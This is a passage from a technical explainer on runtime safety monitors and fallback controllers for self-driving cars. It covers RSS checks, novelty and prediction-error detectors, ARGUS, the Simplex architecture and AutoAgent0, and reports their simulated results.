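The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. The improvement at the T-junction was small because heavy traffic sometimes made Apollo issue an emergency stop command, which takes priority over REDriver's changes.

At the other two junctions, Apollo had been too cautious and stopped when it could have driven through on green. REDriver made it keep going. This is useful if the light really is green and the junction is clear, but Sun and colleagues assume accurate sensor data, and wrongly making the car keep going could cause a crash. REDriver also changes positions and speeds without modelling how they depend on each other, so a repaired trajectory should still go through a physical check like that of Stahl and colleagues.

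### Correct calculations with wrong inputs

A check that makes no calculation errors can still approve a path into an obstacle if the car has failed to recognise that obstacle. Stahl and colleagues' first requirement is that every object is recognised correctly, but they designed their monitor on the assumption that this has already happened. Pek and Althoff likewise assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view.

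In the earlier RSS calculation, suppose the truck is actually stationary but the software reports that it is moving at 15 metres per second. The safe gap should be 41.8 metres, but the monitor calculates 27.7, so it still approves the plan at 40 metres, when the car should already be responding. If the car keeps its speed until the gap reaches 27.7 metres and then takes the half second the rule allows to respond, it hits the truck at about 28 mph. Checking more often wouldn't help, because each check would use the same wrong speed.

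Cruise's pull-over would probably have passed this kind of check as well. The software was not tracking the woman under the car, so a monitor that used the same list of objects would have found the path clear. Certified control depends less on the driving software, but it still relies on the car's sensors. That is one reason to consider giving a monitor its own sensors.

### How much bad behaviour to allow for

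The more hazards a monitor allows for, the harder it becomes to drive in normal traffic. If the RSS formula assumes that the vehicle ahead can stop instantly, the last term disappears, and a car following at 20 metres per second must leave 42 metres instead of 17. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that normal traffic couldn't flow under this assumption. If the formula assumes gentle braking instead, the gap becomes practical, but the proof no longer applies when the vehicle ahead brakes harder than assumed. They want regulators to choose these values because the choice determines which risks everyone accepts.

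*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) considers the extreme case in which every nearby driver is trying to hit the car. In dense traffic, a calculation based on this assumption would predict a collision every few seconds, making it useless. REDriver shows that helpful caution can suddenly become excessive. At the single-direction junction, raising its threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of trajectories it changed from 4 to 43 percent, and the number of runs that obeyed the law fell from 96 to 35. Many good trajectories scored 1, so the higher threshold caused REDriver to change them unnecessarily.

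A common compromise is to assume that other people obey the law. Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for relying on other road users to follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee covers only legal behaviour. They say that if a collision still happens, the car's operator can prove that someone else broke the rules. That proof is useful in court, but the guarantee doesn't protect people who break the rules, as the pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco did.

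The difference is smaller in practice than it sounds, because Pek and Althoff's prediction adjusts when a particular person is seen breaking a rule, and RSS requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else has caused if it safely can. A pedestrian already in the road can therefore count as a hazard even if she shouldn't be there. It is harder to decide how much to slow down for people on the pavement who might step out.

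### Safe driving to the wrong place

In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied commands that cause no collision but make a trip fail. In a simple traffic simulator, they made a planner skip required checkpoints, enter restricted areas or waste so much fuel that the car couldn't finish its trip. They tested each monitor on 108 simulated trips.

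Three monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of these errors, which was almost inevitable because they didn't cover the checkpoints, restricted areas or remaining fuel. With these monitors, between 40 and 48 percent of trips succeeded, compared with 44 percent with no monitor. The result still shows that passing every collision check is weak evidence that the car is doing what it should.

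Tsai and Hariri's own monitor predicts the results of each command several steps ahead and rejects any that would make the car unsafe or the trip impossible. It detected 59 percent of the errors and raised the success rate to 73 percent. A monitor that compared only the car's current state with the trip's requirements detected 41 percent but did not improve the success rate, often because it intervened too late to save the trip.

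The planner in these tests followed explicit rules, and the monitor had an exact description of the trip. On real roads, the monitor's information may be incomplete. If a car drives past a barrier into a closed street, collision checks can miss the mistake. Checking the path against a map of restricted areas would catch it, but only if someone had added the closure. If workers put the barrier up that morning, the only evidence may be in the camera images that the driving software has already misread.

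## Detecting that the driving software is wrong when it is confident

A monitor that checks a trajectory against physics and traffic rules can approve a bad plan if the software has misread the scene. Another approach is to look for signs that the software is unreliable, without working out what the right decision would be. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) lists four places to look: the inputs to a trained component, its internal state, its outputs, and the state of the vehicle it controls.

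Researchers have mainly used four signals: unfamiliar input, disagreement among several models, successive plans that contradict each other, and differences between what the software predicted and what happened. The first three are less useful when the software persists with a wrong decision, because the car may be on an ordinary road, report little uncertainty and produce consistent plans. Prediction error is more useful because it checks the software's predictions against actual events.

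### Unfamiliar input

A trained model is more likely to fail in conditions that its training data didn't cover, so a monitor can measure how unusual the current camera image is. SelfOracle, which Stocco and Calzana (2019) presented in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, does this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving, so it rebuilds similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its error is the average, over all pixels, of

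(original value − rebuilt value)²

SelfOracle averages the errors from several recent images, so that one odd frame doesn't set off an alarm, and compares the average with a threshold. Stocco and Calzana chose the threshold by fitting a statistical distribution to the errors from normal driving and taking the value that only 5 percent, or 1 percent, of them should exceed.

The tests of SelfOracle used three driving networks in a simulator, at up to 30 mph. Most of the 72 simulations added darkness, rain, snow or fog, which the networks had not been trained on. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The false-alarm figures in the table are the percentages of safe windows in which an alarm went off.

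| Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 77% | 12% | 4.6% |
| 1 percent | 56% | 5% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports the 77 percent alongside a 1 percent false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but no single threshold achieved both. At the looser threshold, SelfOracle raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones in altered conditions. False alarms outnumbered correct ones partly because safe windows were much more common than dangerous ones.

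SelfOracle worked almost as well when it had to give six seconds' warning of a crash. Stocco and Calzana advise caution about this result because the simulated weather got worse gradually and was rarely normal. When SelfOracle raised an alarm six seconds before a crash, it may have been detecting heavy rain rather than the approaching crash.

### Unusual scenes and dangerous scenes

The main criticism of SelfOracle, according to *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), is that it has no information from inside the driving network. SelfOracle measures whether an image is unusual, but the driving network may handle an unusual image well.

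In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) changed the size and shape of a box that simulated robots had learned to close. The robots still succeeded in 41 percent of attempts. Three monitors that measured how far the scene differed from earlier successful runs raised a false alarm in every one of those successes.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) found that novelty was no better at predicting the failures of VAD, a driving model. A plan counted as a failure if it was on average more than 2 metres from the human driver's path, or if it led to a collision that the human's path avoided. The paper measured monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Novelty in the camera features had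 an AUROC of 0.50, and novelty in VAD's internal top-down view of the scene had 0.53. Novelty was moderately useful for a different network that maps lanes, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.73.

A familiar scene can also be dangerous. In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) show that errors in predicting other vehicles' paths jumped to a higher level while the number of road users, their speeds and the look of the scene hardly changed. The fatal Uber crash happened on a route the company's test cars had driven many times.

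### Disagreement among several models

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The monitor runs all of them on the current scene and measures how much their predictions differ. Suppose five networks predict how far a van will be from the centre of its lane in one second. If the predictions are 0.1, 0.0, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.1 metres, their standard deviation is 0.1 metres. If they are 0.1, 1.8, 0.0, 2.5 and −0.2 metres, the standard deviation is 1.1 metres, and at least some of the predictions must be badly wrong.

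In Guo and Su's comparison, running an ensemble of several networks took 38.7 milliseconds. A substitute that runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off took 29.4 milliseconds, and a test based on prediction error took about 5.

Agreement is also weak evidence that the networks are right. If all five learned from recordings in which repeating the last action nearly always works, they may all repeat it and produce the same wrong decision to drive on. The spread among a single model's generated actions can be just as uninformative. When Agia and colleagues used it as a warning signal, it caught only 26 percent of the failures in the box-closing task.

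*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows how such a signal can miss a collision. In one simulation, a monitor checked for uncertainty in a planner's scores for its candidate trajectories, and intervened only if a warning lasted for three updates in a row. The warning didn't last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian in the lane. Monitors that checked the trajectory itself, including one based on RSS, avoided the collision. In a second scene, with animals crossing the road, the uncertainty monitor never intervened. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often such monitors fail.

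### Successive plans that contradict each other

Each plan covers several seconds, so it overlaps with the next one. If one plan takes a robot to the left of an obstacle and the next takes it to the right, the robot may be about to hit the obstacle.

Agia and colleagues turned this into a test. At each step, the monitor has the model generate many possible plans, because a good model may have two reasonable options and choose between them at random. The monitor measures the statistical distance between this set of plans and the previous set for the period both cover, and adds up these distances over the run. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds the level that 95 percent of successful runs stayed below.

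In the box-closing task, where the robots mostly failed by behaving erratically, one version of the test caught 99 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 6 percent of successful runs. But when the researchers created conditions in which the robots were steadily wrong, for example by stalling or drifting off course, it caught only 44 percent of failures.

The same weakness would affect a car that keeps heading for an obstacle. A planner like MomAD, which uses old plans to guide new ones, could make the test even less sensitive, because its plans would agree more closely even when they were wrong. In Tempe, the Uber car's plan stayed steady until shortly before impact, so a check for contradictory labels would have had much more to detect than a check for contradictory plans.

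To catch steady failures, Agia and colleagues added a second monitor, a model that answers questions about video. It used the robot's camera images, a description of the task and the time elapsed to assess whether the robot was making progress. Together the two monitors caught 93 percent of steady failures, with a 7 percent increase in the false-alarm rate. With a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. The alarm came an average of 9.6 seconds into the run. Because the method detects failures as they happen, this figure does not measure advance warning.

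The video model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer. That is too slow if the car is approaching a stopped truck and may have two seconds to react. Agia and colleagues argue that a lack of progress doesn't need an immediate response, which is reasonable for a car that fails to set off at a green light.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

A wrong prediction about another road user often leads to a wrong plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that driving models paid attention to the critical vehicle too late in near-collisions, and that replacing wrong predictions with correct ones often improved the plan. A monitor can detect a wrong prediction by comparing it with later measurements, which add more evidence against the prediction the longer the software keeps it.

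Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a standard method for this called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After each measurement, the monitor updates a running total:

*W* = max(0, previous *W* + ln(*g*(*e*) / *f*(*e*)))

Here *e* is the latest prediction error, *f*(*e*) is the probability density of such an error when the predictions are reliable, and *g*(*e*) is its density when they are not. Errors that are more typical of unreliable predictions raise the total *W*, and other errors lower it. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of good predictions doesn't delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *b*. If *b* = ln *N*, false alarms are on average at least *N* measurements apart.

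Suppose the software predicts that a van will stay in the middle of the next lane, but the van drifts towards the car at 1 metre per second. Ten times a second, the monitor compares the van's sideways position with the position the software predicted one second earlier for that moment. The errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres and a mean of zero when predictions are reliable, or 0.4 metres when they are unreliable. The formula therefore adds 10*e* − 2 to the total each time, where *e* is the error in metres. The threshold is ln 10,000, or about 9.2.

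| Seconds since the drift began | Error (metres) | Added to total | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 | 10 |

The cumulative test raises the alarm after 0.6 seconds. Testing each error separately, with one false alarm per 10,000 measurements, would require an error of 0.74 metres and raise the alarm after 0.8 seconds. If the sides of the two vehicles were 1.7 metres apart at the start, the cumulative test would leave 1.1 seconds before they touched.

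Ten thousand measurements of one tracked object take about 17 minutes, so a car tracking twenty objects could have a false alarm every 50 seconds. Raising the threshold to 13.8 would increase the interval between false alarms to about 28 hours per object and delay the alarm in this example by only a tenth of a second. These figures are less reliable for real errors, because successive errors tend to be related and don't follow a single normal distribution.

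The monitor must also compare each measurement with a prediction made long enough beforehand. If the prediction were only a tenth of a second old, every error would be 0.1 metres and the total would stay at zero. Each new prediction would start from the van's latest position, so the software could repeat the same mistake indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

The monitor also needs its own record of each object's positions. A test that relied on the tracking in Uber's software would have restarted whenever the software changed the pedestrian's label.

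*DRARL* (2025) used a related method to find the causes of disengagements (occasions when automated driving ends). It generated 1,000 possible future states for each nearby object and looked for when the object's actual behaviour departed from them. In one case, it identified when a vehicle that should have stayed in its lane began to overtake.

### Prediction-error tests on recorded traffic

Guo and Su tested a more adaptable version of CUSUM with two prediction models and three sets of recorded traffic. Their monitor estimates whether the model is in a period of low or high error and uses a different threshold for each, because an error that is alarming on a quiet motorway may be normal at a busy junction. They created failures at known times by slightly altering vehicles' recorded movements to make the models' predictions worse.

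On average, the alarm came 8.2 steps after the change when the monitor was given the exact distribution of the new errors, and 12.4 steps after when it was given no information about them. Twelve steps would take 1.2 seconds at ten steps per second, but 6 seconds at two steps per second. The AUROC, which reflects both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.95 with full information and 0.895 with none.

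The false-alarm rate was about 0.035, which by the paper's definition means one false alarm every 29 steps. That would be far too many on the road. In a separate simulation with a stricter threshold, false alarms were about 2,200 steps apart and the average delay was 11.2 steps, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM.

One error measure in these tests averages the error over the whole predicted path. A monitor can calculate this only after the predicted period has passed, so the complete score for a three-second prediction would come three seconds after the prediction. Shorter predictions give earlier warnings, but very short ones may hide the error, as the van example shows.

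### Dangers that the plan doesn't respond to

*ARGUS*, a monitor built by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), tests for persistence more directly, by checking whether the car's plan responds to a predicted collision. Twenty times a second, it projects the movements of the car and everyone nearby three seconds ahead and finds when they would first collide. If the car has started to avoid the collision, that moment should move later or disappear from one frame to the next. If it does neither, ARGUS counts the frame as dangerous, and it intervenes when four of the last five frames are dangerous. It also intervenes when the car has stood still for too long without a stop sign or red light.

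Wang and colleagues tested ARGUS with three driving models on 240 simulated routes. They counted an intervention as necessary if it came in the three seconds before a collision or other violation. On average, ARGUS missed 6 percent of the violations, and 36 percent of its interventions were unnecessary. The paper doesn't give an average warning time, and an alarm half a second before a collision would count as a success even if it came too late to brake.

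ARGUS's performance depends heavily on how many dangerous frames it waits for before intervening. On ten routes with one of the models, intervening after a single dangerous frame caught every violation, but 70 percent of the interventions were unnecessary. Waiting for eight dangerous frames out of ten, which takes less than half a second, missed half of the violations. With the chosen setting of four out of five, ARGUS missed none on those routes, and a third of its interventions were unnecessary.

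ARGUS can predict a collision with an obstacle only after detecting the obstacle. It builds its own view of the scene from the car's cameras, which takes about 0.37 seconds on the test computers. When the simulator supplied perfect information instead, ARGUS missed 3 percent of violations, and 31 percent of its interventions were still unnecessary. This suggests most of the false alarms came from its simple predictions of movement, not from mistakes in perception.

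### Training a monitor on past failures

Researchers can train a monitor on examples of failure instead of choosing a warning sign in advance. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) recorded where a driving model's actions differed from a human driver's and trained a second model to predict those differences.

Advani and colleagues did something similar with VAD. Their monitor received only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned trajectory, and reached an AUROC of 0.90. Adding VAD's internal data didn't improve the result. When they rejected the 20 percent of plans with the highest warning scores, 17 percent of the remaining plans failed, compared with 31 percent of all plans.

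Most of those failures were differences from a human driver's path, though, and many such differences are harmless. The AUROC fell to 0.70 for plans that would pass within a metre of another road user. The monitor predicted when a plan would head in the wrong direction with an AUROC of 0.92, but it was close to guessing when Advani and colleagues looked only at sharp bends, because it had mostly learned that plans go wrong more often in turns.

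When a driving model writes out its reasoning, a monitor can also look for errors by checking whether the plan matches the text. This could catch a model that writes that it should stop for a pedestrian but plans to drive on, as the Alpamayo models often did. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested such checks on 100 plans, nine of them unsafe. Seven of the nine contradicted the model's reasoning. Safety monitors that didn't use the reasoning, including SelfOracle, caught at most four.

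However, even when people did the checking, only 27 percent of the plans they marked as inconsistent with the reasoning were unsafe. The other two unsafe plans matched the reasoning, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Failures are often too rare or too varied to set a threshold from, so recent work on robots uses successful runs instead. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) records the highest warning score in each successful run and sets the threshold so that 90 percent of these scores fall below it. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past examples to limit the rate of a particular kind of error. *FailureSpot* (2026) lets the threshold change during the run, because scores may naturally be higher at some stages of a task than at others.

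*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) states the guarantee behind these methods. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the earlier ones, the chance of a false alarm during that run stays below a chosen limit. The limit applies to a whole run, so a 10 percent limit could mean a false alarm on one car journey in ten. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

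The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, which is often when a monitor is most needed. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by training the monitor and setting its threshold on deliberately altered scenes. Early alarms are useful only if they are also selective. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* points out that a monitor can achieve a very early average detection time by raising an alarm at the start of every run.

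## Taking control away: when to switch and what to switch to

An alarm prevents a collision only if a better controller takes over while the car can still avoid it. Engineers usually arrange this with the Simplex architecture, which they have also used in drones and industrial plants.

### The Simplex architecture

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues, describes a design with three parts. An advanced controller runs the machine in normal conditions and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller performs less well but is simple enough for engineers to certify in advance. A decision module, also certified, monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller when necessary. In a self-driving car, the advanced controller is the driving software and the baseline controller is the fallback.

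The fallback can be crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground by rolling it and pulling up.

Certifying a fallback is much harder for city traffic, where the safe action depends on everyone nearby. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem by checking the fallback's plans while the system runs. As with Pek and Althoff's monitor, the car follows a new command only if it comes with a verified way to reach safety, and otherwise continues with the last verified plan. A check that takes too long counts as a failure. Mehmood and colleagues prove that this keeps a system safe even if both the main controller and the fallback are faulty.

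In simulations of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew without the check. With the check, all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart. The proof requires an accurate model of how everything moves, which is easier to supply for simulated aircraft than for city traffic.

Early driving tests were also promising. *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents Simplex-Drive, which pairs a learned driver with a fallback that rules out any combination of speed and direction that would lead to a collision. It stayed safe throughout simulated lane changes in dense traffic, even when the learned driver made unsafe choices, but Wang and colleagues point out that these tests left out the errors of real sensors. On Musau and colleagues' model cars, switching to a cautious controller eliminated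 every collision for one of the controllers they tested.

### When to switch

Checking that the car won't hit anything before the next check is not enough, because by then it may be too late to stop. According to Phan and colleagues, the driving software may keep control only if both of these conditions hold:

- Every state the car could reach during the next decision period, the interval between checks, is safe.
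- Every state the car could be in at the end of that period is one from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

Otherwise, the fallback must take over now. If the obstacle is stationary and the fallback brakes in its lane, the switch must act when

*d* < *s* + *v*(*T* + *δ*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *s* is the stopping distance once the brakes begin to act, *v* is the car's speed, *T* is the decision period, and *δ* is the delay between the decision to switch and the start of braking.

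Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) needs 32 metres to stop once its brakes act. It checks the distance to an obstacle every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes act 0.2 seconds after a switch. The car travels about 6 metres in the combined 0.3 seconds, so it must switch at the first check that finds the obstacle within about 38 metres. If the obstacle is 39 metres away at one check, the driving software can keep control. At the next check, the obstacle is 37 metres away. Switching then leaves 33 metres when the brakes begin to act, but waiting for another check would leave only 31, less than the 32 the car needs.

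This assumes the car holds its speed, but the rule has to allow for anything the driving software might command. If the car could accelerate at 3 m/s² throughout those 0.3 seconds, the switch would have to act about 3 metres earlier.

Every further tenth of a second adds 2 metres. The table shows what some of the delays described earlier would add at 45 mph.

| Further delay | Extra distance | Process must start by |
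|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 38 m |
| Checking every 0.2 s instead of every 0.1 s | 2 m | 40 m |
| Waiting for three more dangerous frames, as Argus does (0.15 s) | 3 m | 41 m |
| Building a separate view of the scene, as Argus does (0.37 s) | 7 m | 45 m |
| Uber's action suppression (1 s) | 20 m | 58 m |

The delays add up, so a monitor with both of Argus's delays would have to start at about 48 metres. The fallback's ability matters just as much. On a wet road where the car needs 52 metres to stop, a monitor with no further delay would have to start at 58 metres instead of 38.

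### Braking, swerving, pulling over or calling a person

Braking in the lane is the simplest fallback. It needs no free space beside the car, and it helps even when it starts too late to prevent a crash. It is the wrong choice where stopping would leave the car in danger, such as on a railway crossing or in the path of a vehicle running a red light.

Hard braking also endangers the driver behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 45 mph, 15 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a speed difference of about 23 mph. That collision would be much less serious than hitting a pedestrian at 45 mph, but much worse than driving over a plastic bag.

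Swerving can still avoid a crash when it is too late to stop, but it relies on perception that may have just failed. It is also a poor choice if the obstacle might move in the same direction as the car swerves, as in Tempe.

Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, which suits a car that still drives well but shouldn't continue its trip. But it takes several seconds of driving and requires working perception, an accurate map and a free space at the kerb. Pulling over is therefore the wrong response when the car's perception is in doubt, or when someone may be under the car after a collision.

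A person can often make sense of a scene that confuses the software, such as a police officer waving traffic into the wrong lane. But a car at 45 mph travels 40 metres in two seconds, so a person who takes that long to react can't be the fallback for an obstacle 38 metres away. There may also be nobody in the driver's seat. Wang and colleagues note that cars at automation Level 4 and above have to handle the fallback themselves.

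A car can combine these options by braking first and choosing what to do next as it slows. Braking at 7 m/s² takes it from 45 mph to about 21 mph in 1.5 seconds. A swerve or a pull-over is then easier to control, and a remote operator has more time to look.

More than one part of the software may have to switch at the same time. Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose mission planner sends it back to its last charging station when its battery runs low. The rover is sure to have enough power for the trip only if its navigation software also switches to a controller that retraces its route. Similarly, when a car is pulling over, its route planner must stop requesting a left turn.

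### A fallback can persist with a wrong decision too

A fallback usually aims to bring the car to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition, but the risk doesn't have to be minimal. Koopman points out that SAE J3016, the standard that defines the term, explicitly excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in an unlit motorway lane meets the definition, but may be in more danger than if it had continued to the next exit.

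Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco was meant to reach such a state, but the car dragged a pedestrian along the road as it pulled over. In this case, the fallback itself persisted with a wrong decision. The basic Simplex design offers little protection against this, because its decision module monitors the driving software for errors and relies on the fallback being safe. Engineers can certify a pull-over on the assumption that the car has detected everyone nearby, but the certification gives no assurance of safety when the car has missed someone.

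In *Dynamic Simplex*, Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) found a milder example in the CARLA simulator. They paired a learned driver with CARLA's autopilot as the fallback and tested each setup 30 times on each track. On one track, the autopilot failed to finish any of its 30 runs. A version of Simplex that switched to the autopilot and never switched back also failed every time, although the learned driver alone failed only once.

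A fallback therefore needs its own checks. Before moving a stationary car, it should locate every pedestrian and cyclist, as Koopman recommends. While the fallback runs, a monitor should compare the car's progress with the progress expected from the manoeuvre. For example, if a wheel spins when the car commands gentle acceleration, something may be holding the car back.

The fallback also needs its own backup, usually an immediate stop if the car is moving slowly. Koopman notes that the so-called immediate stop that ended Cruise's pull-over was gradual. It took three seconds, although the car was travelling at less than 8 mph and could have stopped in about half a second.

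### Giving control back

Many Simplex designs can switch from the main controller to the backup but not back again. That makes sense if the car is about to park, but a car that braked for a pedestrian should continue its trip once the pedestrian has crossed the road.

Giving control back to the driving software is risky when it persists with a wrong decision, because braking doesn't correct the decision. Suppose the software has classified a stopped truck as moving. The fallback slows the car until it could easily stop before reaching the truck, so the switching rule lets the driving software take control again. The software still classifies the truck as moving, so it accelerates, and the fallback has to brake again. The car lurches towards the truck, and avoids hitting it only if the switch acts in time on every cycle.

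One remedy is to keep the fallback in control for a minimum time, called a dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. The robot's normal controller regains control only when the dwell time has passed and its next command would leave the robot in a state that the fallback can handle. The dwell time prevents rapid switching, which can make a system unstable even if both controllers are stable on their own. But meeting these conditions doesn't show that the original error has gone, so the car in the truck example would still lurch, though less often.

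Luo and colleagues' system switches to the fallback quickly, using a small network that estimates each controller's speed and risk of collision. Before switching back, it simulates many possible futures over the next three stretches of road, with a penalty for frequent switching. There is time for this slower calculation because the fallback is driving in the meantime. The system never switches back at junctions, on roundabouts or during lane changes.

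On the first track, where the learned driver alone failed all 30 runs, the one-way version took a median of 251 seconds. The version that planned its returns took 152 seconds and failed once. A version that returned control whenever that looked best at the moment took 129 seconds, but it failed twice and switched back 4.5 times per run, compared with 2.4 for the planning version. With temporary camera faults, this version failed to finish much more often than the others. These results depend on the simulator's traffic and on a fairly weak learned driver, but they support taking control away quickly and being more cautious about returning it.

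Frequent switching can also be a sign that a monitor intervenes too late. In Tsai and Hariri's tests, the monitor that checked only the current state of the trip switched to its fallback about 30 times per trip. The monitor that looked ahead was more successful and switched about five times per trip.

### Argus: following, stopping and going round

Argus, the monitor by Wang and colleagues that checks whether a plan responds to a predicted collision, also includes a fallback that can keep driving. It is based on the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another vehicle. The car's acceleration is

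*a*(1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*g*/*s*)²)

where *a* is the maximum acceleration, *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ is its desired speed, *s* is the gap to the vehicle ahead and *g* is the desired gap. The desired gap grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in. On an empty road, the car speeds up until it reaches *v*₀. As the gap shrinks towards *g*, the last term makes it slow down.

The formula normally considers one vehicle ahead. Argus applies it to every road user that it predicts the car will hit and to every obstacle on the path. It also treats red lights and stop signs as stationary objects. The car then drives at the lowest resulting speed. If something blocks the road, the fallback divides the surroundings into one-metre squares, marks the blocked ones and searches for a way round.

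Meanwhile, the original driving model keeps planning. It regains control after 20 frames in a row, or one second, without a predicted hazard. This is a better test than switching back after a fixed time because it checks the driving model's current plans. In a trial on ten routes, Argus succeeded on four when it waited for 10 safe frames, six when it waited for 20 and five when it waited for 40. These results differ by only one or two routes, so the best waiting time remains uncertain.

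Wang and colleagues tested Argus in CARLA with three driving models and averaged the results over five repetitions. The table shows results on 220 short routes, each with a difficult encounter. A successful run reaches the destination in time without any violation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation.

| Driving model | Success alone | Success with Argus | Score alone | Score with Argus | Collisions per km alone | Collisions per km with Argus |
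|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 39.3 | 60.2 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 44.6 | 68.6 | 10.7 | 4.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 43.3 | 67.0 | 10.7 | 5.2 |

Argus reduced collisions by 51 percent on average and cut how often cars got stuck by three quarters. Even with perfect information about its surroundings, it reduced collisions by only 57 percent, so many of the remaining collisions probably came from late interventions, poor predictions of movement or the fallback's own driving.

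The choice of objects to respond to mattered most. On the ten trial routes with UniAD, the plain car-following formula had 12.3 collisions per kilometre. Searching for a way round obstacles reduced this to 8.9, and responding to every predicted collision reduced it to zero.

Argus also worked with Apollo, the modular system that Sun and colleagues had used to test REDriver. On the 220 routes, Apollo scored 37.2 alone, 52.4 with REDriver and 60.6 with Argus.

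The paper's headline 150 percent improvement in driving score is less impressive than it sounds. It is the average of a 54 percent improvement on the short routes and a 247 percent improvement on 20 long ones. On the long routes, the models' average score rose from about 0.6 to 1.8 out of 100, and no model completed a route with or without Argus.

The fallback would also need different settings on a real road. Wang and colleagues set its comfortable braking rate to 20 m/s², twice the hardest braking that Esquer and colleagues assume for a compact car. When both vehicles travel at 20 metres per second, the desired gap is only 9 metres, compared with nearly 17 in the earlier RSS example. The paper's proof that the fallback never rear-ends the vehicle ahead therefore wouldn't apply to a real car with these settings.

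### AutoAgent0: finding another way when braking isn't enough

*AutoAgent0* (2026) addresses the problem that a car can brake safely and then never get moving again. A perception system separate from the driving model checks the model's trajectories before the car follows them. It rejects any that would make the car hit a vehicle within 1.5 seconds or a pedestrian within 3 seconds. It looks further ahead if the car's stopping time plus half a second is longer than that.

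If every trajectory fails, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, uses the front camera images to choose one of 15 manoeuvres. These include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, changing lanes, making a three-point turn and using the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software then tries different speeds and distances for the chosen manoeuvre and runs the same safety check on each result. If none passes, the model receives the reasons and chooses again. After three failed choices, the car brakes.

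The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of CARLA routes in which each ordinary route has a counterpart with something unusual, such as animals on the road. With Argus, the share of successful routes rose from 32 to 69 percent for UniAD, from 63 to 83 percent for SparseDriveV2 and from 85 to 90 percent for BridgeDrive. BridgeDrive, the best of the three, improved least, so Argus's large gains with weak driving models may not carry over to strong ones.

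The next table adds the parts of the system to SparseDriveV2 one at a time. Until the last row, the fallback only brakes.

| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With trajectory checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With improved perception for the checks | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |

Checking trajectories and braking prevented almost four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer cars finished their routes. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations, but with almost three times as many collisions as braking with the same perception. A developer who cared only about collisions would choose the third row. Choosing the manoeuvre well also matters, since picking one at random gave 0.210 collisions per route and a success rate of 73 percent.

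In a second simulator with photorealistic images, AutoAgent0 raised SparseDriveV2's success rate over 280 scenarios from 49 to 64 percent but lowered its comfort score from 93 to 76.

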